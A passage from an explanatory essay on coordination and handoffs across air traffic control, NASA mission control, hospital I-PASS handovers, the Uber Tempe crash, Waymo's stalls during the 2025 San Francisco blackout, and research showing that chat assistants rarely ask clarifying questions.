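| The first centre approves it | Considers the matter settled and turns to about 30 other flights | Expects to fly around the storms | Not yet involved |
| The receiving centre restores the old route | Does not know that anyone has reopened the decision | Assumes that the centre knows about the storms, and accepts | Lacks full weather data for the area and is concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast |

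The old route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled while the crew waited for a gap. When fuel began to run low, they decided to fly through the storms to Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

The captain had the best chance of preventing this, as the only one of the three who knew about both the storms and the return to the old route. The mistake follows the pattern of the fundamental common ground breakdown, except that the captain had an instruction from the centre to interpret as well as silence. The captain could easily suppose that controllers had considered the weather before issuing it. The captain's acceptance may have misled the controllers in turn, since they would expect a crew that knew of storms ahead to object.

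### How common ground decays

The dispatcher and the captain briefly shared all the important information about the new route. Klein and colleagues argue that partners lose common ground in some areas even as they build it in others, because they keep receiving different information and interpreting it differently.

People's information about this flight went out of date twice. Storms made the filed route unsafe, and then the receiving centre reversed a decision that the dispatcher thought was final. Like the pilot whose altitude limits disappeared, the dispatcher had a true belief that became false without any sign of the change. The dispatcher had 30 other flights to handle and was unlikely to check for changes.

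The receiving controllers had different data and a different job, so the storms that worried the dispatcher were not their main concern. They also received the new route without the reason for the change.

### Why the reason matters more than the order

An order alone is enough as long as nothing interferes with it. Suppose the receiving centre needed the airspace on the new route for other traffic. A controller who knew only the route could accept or reject it, but one who knew it was meant to keep the aircraft clear of thunderstorms could also look for another way around them or ask the captain whether the detour was still necessary.

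But the captain did know the reason, and accepted the old route anyway. People who know the reason for a decision have to check that it has reached whoever can overturn it. The captain could have said that the old route led back towards the storms and asked whether the centre knew about them. That takes a few seconds on a busy radio frequency, a small burden compared with circling until fuel runs low.

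Flight controllers at NASA's mission control in Houston routinely passed on such reasons when they changed shifts. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a space shuttle power unit with a hydraulic leak. The decision was to leave the unit on during re-entry, but the controller going off shift thought it should be off, so that the shuttle would not depend on a part that might fail. The next controller heard this view and the reason for it, and so could argue for it if anyone reopened the question. When the receiving centre reopened the question of the Miami flight's route, the dispatcher was not there to argue for the route, and the captain did not argue for it either.

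### How people guard a handoff

Patterson and colleagues listed 21 strategies for handoffs and looked for them in observers' notes from four workplaces. They found 19 in use in one or more of the workplaces, at least when people thought them necessary. The table shows some of the differences.

| | Shuttle mission control | Nuclear power plants | Railroad dispatching | Ambulance dispatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
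| Hours of observation | 67 | 177 | 60 | 118 |
| Usual length of an update | 10 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–10 minutes | 1–5 minutes |
| Person leaving writes a summary first | Yes | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Update includes the team's views on changes of plan | Yes | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Others overhear the update | Always, for some positions | Not observed | Not observed | Often |
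| Person leaving stays to watch the newcomer work | For an hour | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Newcomer repeats the information back | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |

In all four workplaces, people normally handed over face to face, so the incoming worker could ask questions. Workers also made it obvious who was in charge. In the dispatch centres, for example, the incoming worker took over the outgoing worker's seat and audio system, and one ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones too early. If a short critical job was under way, the outgoing worker finished it first. Controllers at mission control once delayed a handover for several hours because they had not yet worked out what was wrong with a power unit.

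A handoff can also improve what a team knows, because a newcomer may notice a mistake that everyone else has got used to. In 16 shift changes in mission control, newcomers asked 75 questions, eight of them meant to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The captain of the Miami flight needed someone at the receiving centre to ask a question like that.

Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of the strategies prevented errors. They also based their list partly on earlier research in mission control, which could help explain why mission control seems to use so many of the strategies.

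### A hospital programme with measured results

Hospitals provide more direct evidence. In 1995, a surgeon in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient, Willie King. A clerk had entered the wrong leg in the records, and one nurse did not mention this when handing over to another. Such cases encouraged hospitals to look for standard ways of handing over patients.

One of them is I-PASS, which Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced for resident physicians, doctors in specialist training, at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for what a handoff should contain:

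- *illness severity*, or how sick the patient is;
- *patient summary*;
- *action list*, or what the next doctor has to do;
- *situation awareness and contingency planning*, or what might happen and what to do then;
- *synthesis by receiver*, in which the next doctor sums up what they have heard.

The contingency plan, like the shuttle controller's explanation, prepares the person taking over for a change in circumstances. Patterson and colleagues never saw the synthesis step. Klein and colleagues' concern that people report back only when they are unsure does not apply here, because I-PASS requires a summary every time.

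The programme also included training, observation of residents by senior doctors, and a campaign to keep it going. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that, across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 per 100 admissions before the programme to 18.8 after it was introduced, a drop of 23 percent. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients that better care would have avoided, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

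Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* points out that Starmer and colleagues did not assign hospitals to the programme at random or follow a comparison group over the same period. Something else that changed at those hospitals might therefore have reduced errors. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed about the same, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before the programme and 2.8 after. This makes it less likely that errors fell because patients were healthier in the second period, but it does not rule out other improvements in care. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Because the programme combined several measures, the results cannot show how much the receiver's summary contributed.

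Later studies also found that such programmes improve handoffs, but it is less clear whether they improve patients' health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine handoff elements were still notably better after 18 months, but readmissions, urinary infections and blood clots did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides handoffs, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. A 2023 study by Starmer and others in 32 hospitals found that reports of harm from poor handoffs fell by 47 percent, but it too compared periods before and after the change.

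Doctors also have to keep using the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the method's most evident limitation. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors.

### Listening in on mission control

Even with a good handoff, the dispatcher would have had to hear the next conversation to learn that someone had reversed the decision. Controllers in space shuttle mission control could hear each other's conversations over voice loops, audio channels on which people in different rooms could talk and listen. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, describes these loops based on more than 130 hours of observation during missions and simulations.

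Each controller usually listened to at least four loops at once but could speak on only one at a time. One loop carried brief reports to the flight director, who made the final decisions, and another carried conversation with the astronauts. A third connected the controller to specialists in a back room, and a fourth was for meetings with controllers of related systems. Controllers set the volume of each loop separately so that the most important was the loudest.

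During the ascent of space shuttle mission STS-76, a specialist noticed that hydraulic fluid was running low. The specialist and the controller for mechanical systems separately estimated the leak rate and compared their figures, which were between 0.3 and 0.6 percent a minute. A leak of 1 percent a minute would have meant aborting the ascent. The controller then told the flight director about the leak, and many other controllers began listening to the mechanical team's voice loop.

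The mechanical controller at first recommended shortening the mission from seven days to three. The flight director would need to know how this would affect all the other systems, and the controllers who had listened in had more time to work out their answers. They heard the recommendation without anyone having to decide who needed it, and the team did not have to predict what its partners might fail to ask.

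Listening in takes attention, and a dispatcher with 30 flights could not follow every centre that handled them. NASA's mission controllers managed it because the agency had organized the voice loops around who depended on whom, and because experienced listeners mostly listened for anything unexpected. Patterson and colleagues observed a system that people liked and used well, but did not compare it with mission control without loops.

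### Interruptions and interrupted checklists

The loops also helped controllers decide when to interrupt. A controller who needed a colleague on another team first listened to that team's loop to judge how busy the colleague was. The caller then named the colleague and themselves, and the colleague answered "Go ahead" or "Standby". While the mechanical controller was reporting the leak on STS-76, the booster engine controller waited for a pause before giving a less urgent update. In an emergency, anyone could call "Break! Break!" to get everyone's attention, but controllers rarely did.

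These manners matter because an interruption can make someone skip a step. Klein and colleagues mention aviation accidents in which a controller's request for information interrupted a checklist. Interruptions can also come from inside the cockpit, as one did in Madrid on August 20, 2008.

The crew of a Spanair MD-82 were working through the checklist that follows engine start. Its last item was the flaps and slats, parts of the wing that extend to give more lift at takeoff. According to Spain's accident investigators, before the crew reached that item, the captain told the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they did not go back to it. On a later checklist, the first officer recited the correct flap setting, although the flaps were not extended. An alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The aircraft stalled just after takeoff, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

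A person who returns to an interrupted task has to remember where they left off, usually without notes. In an experiment published in 2014, Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick had people repeat a fixed sequence of steps from memory. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of errors in the sequence, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. In 2003, Trafton and others found that people resumed a task faster if they had eight seconds' warning before an interruption. "Standby" gives a busy controller a similar chance to reach a stopping point or memorize their place.

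To judge whether a partner is free, people need to know what the partner is doing and how important the new message is. In a study of an emergency call centre, Julie Dugdale and colleagues found that staff relied on seeing each other at work. But the Spanair captain interrupted a checklist he was taking part in, so seeing a partner's work is not enough on its own. A partner who interrupts a checklist also has to help restore it, for example by going back to the last item both remember completing.

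### The commander's call and the limits of a shared display

If everyone had been able to see the same weather map, the receiving centre might have known about the storms, but the captain still could not have been sure that it did. The brigade commander in the Army exercise faced this problem when he radioed a staff officer about an event that was already on the large map in front of them both.

Clark and his son could see each other looking at the shell on the beach, but the Army's map did not show who had looked at it. The commander had evidence only that the officer could have seen the change, which is below even the lowest rung of the joint action ladder. His call supplied the missing evidence because the officer could answer it.

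A voice loop has the same weakness, because a silent listener may not be paying attention. Controllers therefore called people by name and waited for a reply, and the astronauts repeated commands back. The loops carried conclusions as well as data. "There is a hydraulic leak" is more useful to an electrical controller than a screen of fluid levels, which that controller might misread.

Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) think that even "knowledge in common" is too weak a basis for coordinating complex work, because people share activities as well as concepts. On this view, the staff officer needed to know both that the event had happened and what the brigade was going to do about it. This is close to Klein and colleagues' point about passing on intent, but Carroll and colleagues also include the partners' professional community, their social ties and how they develop over time.

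### When a machine hands over the work

A machine can avoid some of these difficulties. In most of the handoffs Patterson and colleagues studied, the person who left could not be reached afterwards. Software can stay available and keep a complete record. But Klein and colleagues expected automated agents to work for long periods with only occasional supervision. A person called in to help would then have to catch up quickly on work they had not followed for hours or days. They might also have much less than the ten minutes of a shuttle handover, as when a car returns control to its driver.

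A complete record does not solve this problem, because the person still has to find what matters in it. Mission control had automatic logs of changes in sensor readings, but the logs could not highlight significant changes, unexpected events or unusual plans. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommended them as a supplement to conversation between people, not a replacement.

Language models can now write the summary. Vince Hartman and colleagues tested this in 2024 with notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a hospital ward. Three emergency physicians rated 50 model-written notes 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for notes by physicians. They judged that none of the model's notes posed a critical risk to a patient.

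Christopher Williams and colleagues compared physicians' summaries of 100 hospital stays with a model's. Such summaries tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Reviewers who did not know who had written each summary rated the model's about as good overall as the physicians'. The model's summaries were more concise but left out more, and they averaged 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the physicians'. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, so current ones may make fewer mistakes.

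An omission is particularly hard for the next doctor to catch. If a summary does not mention that a patient reacted badly to a drug, the doctor has no reason to ask about it, and may take a fluent, well-organized page as a sign that nothing is missing. In both experiments, reviewers judged finished text. In the workplaces that Patterson and colleagues studied, the newcomer could also question the person leaving. A language model can answer questions too, so researchers could test the whole handoff by letting the next doctor question the model before taking over, then counting the facts the doctor still did not know.

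## Driverless cars that call on people: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2025

Someone who has to take over a moving car may have only seconds to do so. On March 18, 2018, a car that the ride-hailing company Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and it gave the operator in the driver's seat a fifth of a second's warning. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sent so many requests for help that the staff could not keep up.

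### Less than six seconds in Tempe

The test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour at night on a road with street lights. Uber required its operator to watch the road, keep her hands and feet near the controls, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

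| Seconds before impact | What the software took the pedestrian for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Predicted that it would stay where it was |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Predicted the same |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Expected it to drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | Switched between these two predictions |
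| 2.6 | A bicycle | Predicted that it would stay where it was |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Expected it to ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Placed it partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Found that it could no longer steer around it, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
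| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

Every time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of their earlier positions, so it kept treating someone who was steadily crossing the road as a new object. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber added the one-second delay because, like the designers of autopilot alarms, it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When a collision seemed avoidable only by very hard braking, the software waited a second to check the hazard and let the operator take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just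 to soften an impact.

The operator looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to records, the phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly, and doing too little about complacency. The other contributing factors it cited were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

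The operator clearly breached her duty by watching a video, but people are poor monitors of automation. Research that the NTSB cites shows that they do worse when the automation rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and each uneventful trip gave her more reason to take the car's silence as a sign that all was well. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

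Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 of the 20. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research group's track test, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

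After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on and stopped discarding an object's history when its classification changed. It phased out the delay and let the car brake to soften an impact. It also went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

### How long does a driver need?

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted the same operator that it was about to stop driving itself, and she took control three seconds later. That is close to the experimental average of about 2.7 seconds, which Bo Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 by combining 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device.

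Individual times vary widely around the average, however. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Drivers may also take the wheel before they understand the traffic. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds to respond acted sooner than those who had seven, but checked their mirrors less and made worse decisions.

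These figures suggest that a warning could hardly have saved the pedestrian once the operator had looked away. The NTSB calculated that full braking two seconds before impact could have stopped the car in time. If the operator needed three seconds to respond, the alert would have had to come five seconds before impact, when the software had only just detected something and placed it outside the car's path. The software's repeated changes of classification were an early sign of trouble, but an alert 3.8 seconds before impact would have left her time only to slow the car, and similar alerts would probably have sounded often for no reason. Letting the car brake itself was a better remedy because it would have avoided the operator's three-second delay.

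The United Nations' rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, takes this approach. It covers cars that drive themselves in their lane while the driver does something else. If such a car signals the driver to take over and gets no response, it must bring itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the signal began. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent.

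Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the experiments and 50 times the warning in Tempe. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would still have missed the deadline, so the car needs a way to handle the situation if nobody responds. Uber never allowed its operators to look away, so the comparison with Tempe is not quite fair. But Uber also relied on the operator in the emergencies that the UN rule leaves to the car.

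### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A Waymo taxi has no one in the driver's seat to take over. In an ambiguous situation, its software can request advice from remote staff, who do not drive the car. About half of them work in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across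 Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the same explanation.

A Waymo manager later told city officials that the cars had coped well early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the cars reached more intersections with dark traffic lights in the evening, their requests for help increasingly overloaded the remote staff. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

By the standards of the Basic Compact, each car behaved much better than the one in Tempe. It detected its own uncertainty and alerted a partner while it was still stopped safely at the junction, but then blocked the road until someone replied.

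The SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, cites Waymo's disclosure that its 829 cars operating in the affected area stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of about two per car. In 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually continued by itself. The filing also reports that police, fire and ambulance dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

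A stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the city had sent companies two messages telling them to keep cars out of the area. Sixteen minutes after the second message, a dispatcher was still on hold trying to get the car moved. In terms of the joint action ladder, the city knew it had sent the messages but had no evidence that anyone had acted on them.

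The hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response until the mayor texted the company. This supports the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who told Fortune (2025) that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because the software's rule for when to ask for help determined how much work the managers had to plan for.

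### Four kinds of coordination cost

This waiting and telephoning was effort spent on coordination rather than moving passengers or patients. Klein and colleagues draw on earlier research to name four kinds of coordination cost, all of which occurred in San Francisco.

| Cost | What it consists of | In the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronization | Waiting for someone else to finish before starting | Cars standing at junctions until staff were free |
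| Communication | The effort of managing a handoff | Questions from cars, and dispatchers' calls to the hotline |
| Redirection | Effort wasted before everyone has heard about a change of direction | Cars still on the streets after Waymo suspended the service |
| Diagnosis | Finding the cause of a problem that involves many parties | City staff trying to separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the power cut |

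Redirecting the cars was particularly slow. The city received most reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, while Waymo was bringing its cars back in waves. Diagnosis was still incomplete months later. The SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency workers had moved a car themselves, while Waymo told KQED there were two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

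Many of these costs fell on people who had never agreed to work with Waymo. Clark and Brennan's costs of grounding fall on the people in a conversation, who can decide whether another question is worth asking. But the ambulance crew had no say in how often Waymo's cars requested confirmation.

Coordination also takes more effort as the number of participants grows. Klein and colleagues point out that nobody would run a 400-metre relay with 24 runners, although each would be fresher than a runner in a team of four. The larger team would need 23 handoffs instead of three, and each one loses time. In a discussion, the opportunities for misunderstanding can grow even faster, because four people form six pairs while 24 form 276.

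Each of Waymo's cars contacted the remote staff separately, so the number of requests grew only in proportion to the number of cars and how often each one sent a request. Waiting times grew less evenly, because an extra request hardly delays other cars while some staff are free, but delays every car behind it in the queue once all of them are busy.

### How many people does a fleet need?

Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The number of staff its questions keep busy is

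staff = cars × questions per car per hour × seconds per question / 3,600

Suppose each car normally asks one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. During a blackout affecting 800 cars, each car asks six questions an hour, and each answer takes a minute because a dark junction is harder to judge. These rates are invented.

| | Cars | Questions per car per hour | Seconds per question | Staff kept busy |
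|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 3,000 | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Blackout, affected cars | 800 | 6 | 60 | 80 |
| Blackout, other cars | 2,200 | 1 | 30 | 18 |

On a normal day, the 70 staff are busy only about a third of the time, so a car gets an answer almost immediately. In the blackout, the fleet needs 98 people, and a queue forms. The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new questions. If the affected cars drive for ten minutes between questions, the wait levels off at about four minutes, with roughly 270 of the 800 cars stopped at any moment. Cars in other cities also wait four minutes unless staff give some questions priority. The example leaves out the traffic jams that stopped cars cause, which could prompt more questions.

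On a normal day, the cars' problems are largely unrelated, so few cars need help at once. A company that looked only at such a day would conclude that it had nearly three times the staff it needed. During a blackout, however, hundreds of cars have the same problem at the same time.

An outage also leads the cars to ask nearly the same question, so one answer could serve many of them. In the example, halving each affected car's questions to three an hour would reduce the staff needed to 58, and the lasting queue would disappear without any hiring. Waymo took this approach. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, as saying that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out". Like a shuttle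 controller's report on a voice loop, one message can update many partners at once. The remaining risk is that the general answer will be wrong at a particular junction, and a car that would once have asked will go ahead.

Asking for help is therefore safe only while someone has time to answer. Stopping to wait is a sensible fallback for one car, but not for hundreds on the same streets. Tambe's software agents weighed the burden of each message against the harm of leaving it out, and a car's question is a far greater burden when hundreds of others are already waiting. A car cannot tell from its own junction how long the queue is, but the company could tell it. The car could then park out of the way before asking, or avoid the area altogether.

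### What regulators have done since

At a state regulator's conference in January 2026, Waymo said only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later disclosed the number of stalls but kept their locations and durations confidential. The SFMTA asked the state to make such data public and to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with city agencies.

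At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologized for its poor communication. It said it had updated its cars and improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that the company could not say how many people it had added. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and the senator then asked the federal road safety agency to investigate how the industry uses remote staff.

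Waymo's cars were involved in more gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to keep such cars from blocking emergency workers.

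A California law passed in 2024 requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. The rule would have spared the dispatcher most of a 53-minute call had it been in force. But it doesn't cover the requests that cars send to operators. A company short of staff could meet it by moving people from handling those requests to answering phones, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

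## Chat assistants that assume they have understood

Waymo's cars sent more questions than the company's staff could answer. Chat assistants, the language models that people talk to by typing, tend to ask too few. When a request is ambiguous, they usually pick one reading and answer it in full.

Suppose a landlord types, "Write a short reference for Sam, who is moving to Leeds." Sam might need the reference for a job or for a new home. If the assistant guesses that it is for a job, it writes 150 words on how well Sam works. The landlord replies, "No, I'm his landlord. He needs it to rent a flat," and the assistant writes another 150 words. If the assistant first asks, "Is this for a job or for renting a home?", the landlord answers, "Renting. I'm his landlord," and gets the right reference.

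| | Wrong guess, then correction | Question first | Right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Words the user types | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Words the assistant writes | 300 | 160 | 150 |
| Total words | 322 | 175 | 161 |

The wrong guess and the question both lead to four messages, but the guess produces 147 more words, nearly all of them in an unwanted draft. If Sam's employer had typed the same request, though, the guess would have been right and the question would have added two unnecessary messages.

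This landlord can spot the mistake in the first line. A wrong guess about which spreadsheet column to add up is easier to miss, because the answer looks as complete as a correct one. Like the flight management system's prompt response to a new runway, a finished answer shows only that the machine acted on some reading of the request, even though it seems to be evidence from the top of the joint action ladder.

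### Asking, acknowledging and following up

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted how often models do the things by which people establish that they understand each other. They called these grounding acts and chose three:

- a clarification asks about something the partner has already said, to head off a misunderstanding;
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding;
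- a follow-up asks for more information, which implies that the speaker has understood so far.

One way to tell a follow-up question from a clarification question is to put "OK" in front of it. A follow-up sounds natural, as in "OK, are you happy about the new job?", but a clarification sounds odd, as in "OK, do you mean the new job?"

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative based on the conversation up to that point. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, while the model congratulated her on the responsibility.

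On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, 28 percent of the human supporters' messages were follow-ups, compared with 11 percent of the model's. People asked for clarification in 3 percent of their messages, and the model never did.

Acknowledgements made up 13 percent of people's messages and 1 percent of the model's. This gap is partly due to the definition, because a message counted only if it did nothing except acknowledge. Models write many replies that begin with sympathy and go on to advice, and these did not count.

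### Who repairs the conversation?

These models only stood in for people in old conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when people use assistants for their own purposes. They analysed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant.

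They sorted the messages into three groups. Some advance the conversation by giving the expected reply, acknowledging or following up. Others deal with possible ambiguity by clarifying or by "overresponding", giving more than the partner asked for. The rest address a failure that has already happened. A user can repair it by correcting the assistant ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"), reformulate the request, or abandon the conversation and start again.

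| Share of that party's messages | AI as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs | 18% | 3% |
| User reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that users clarified three times as often as the models did, but the people who played the assistant clarified no more often than the models. The clearer difference is that users had to make more repairs with the models, which suggests that the human assistants needed fewer questions to avoid misunderstandings. Some of this difference may come from what people were asking for, because the tasks in the three collections differed.

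Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models, compared with 1.7 times as many when a person played the assistant. WildChat users with several sessions began 10.7 percent of them by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour, having given up on repairing the old conversation.

Trouble early in a conversation predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, the chance that a user's first reply would address a failure was 12 percent. If it did, the chance that the next one would too was 30 percent. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 8 and 32 percent. One misunderstanding might lead to another, but a difficult request or a demanding user could also cause both failures. GPT-4o-mini labelled all these messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 108.

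### A benchmark that rewards asking

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the request alone, what the user would have to do next. It did only modestly better than chance, so they kept the requests for which its predictions were correct and most confident.

The assistant has to match its response to the kind of request. "I need to remove a heart" needs a clarification, since the user could mean surgery or a picture. A request for a heading for a marketing agency's website needs a follow-up. A request to convert one precisely named data type into another needs neither.

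Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, scored 23 percent on average, while choosing at random would have scored 33. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed and about 2 percent of the time when one was. Roughly a quarter of the test requests needed no question, so a program that never asked anything would have scored about 24 percent, almost the same as the models.

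Rifts is a strict test. For example, it requires a clarifying question in response to "What causes tailbone pain?", although many people who type this would be content with a list of common causes. A low score therefore shows that models rarely ask for clarification, but some users may have been no worse off without it.

### One task, all at once or in pieces

To measure the harm, researchers need tasks with answers they can check. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 such tasks and divided each request into pieces. One is a school maths problem that asks how long a boy called Jay will need to get to 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his sister, his speed, the target of 60 and finally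 the melting.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. If the assistant asked about something, the user could supply the relevant piece. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so an assistant could make several attempts, compared with only one when it was given the full request.

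The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, performance was 39 percent lower when the request came in pieces. To check whether the rewording had caused the drop, they also put all the pieces into a single message as a list, and the models kept 95 percent of their original performance. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, show the pattern.

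| Task | Full request | Pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97 | 96 | 68 |
| Querying a database | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Giving commands to other software | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Captioning a table | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| School maths | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Summarizing documents | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Each model attempted each task ten times, so the researchers could separate ability from reliability. The models' best attempts were only 16 percent worse when the request came in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that solved a problem in one conversation could easily fail the same problem in the next. Turning down the randomness in the models' output did not solve this.

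Laban and colleagues think the main reason is that models commit to an answer too early. The first four of the five pieces about Jay give an answer of three hours. The last piece, about melting snowballs, cuts his progress to 12 an hour, so the right answer becomes five hours. A model that has already answered three hours has to discard that solution, but models tended to build on their earlier answers, which made later ones longer and more muddled. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two models that reasoned before each reply did no better, and their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

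An experiment with reminders supports this explanation. When the user ended the conversation by restating every piece, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77. It scored 91 when it received the same pieces in a single message at the start of a conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation was still lowering its score. Repeating all the pieces so far in every message raised the score only to 65.

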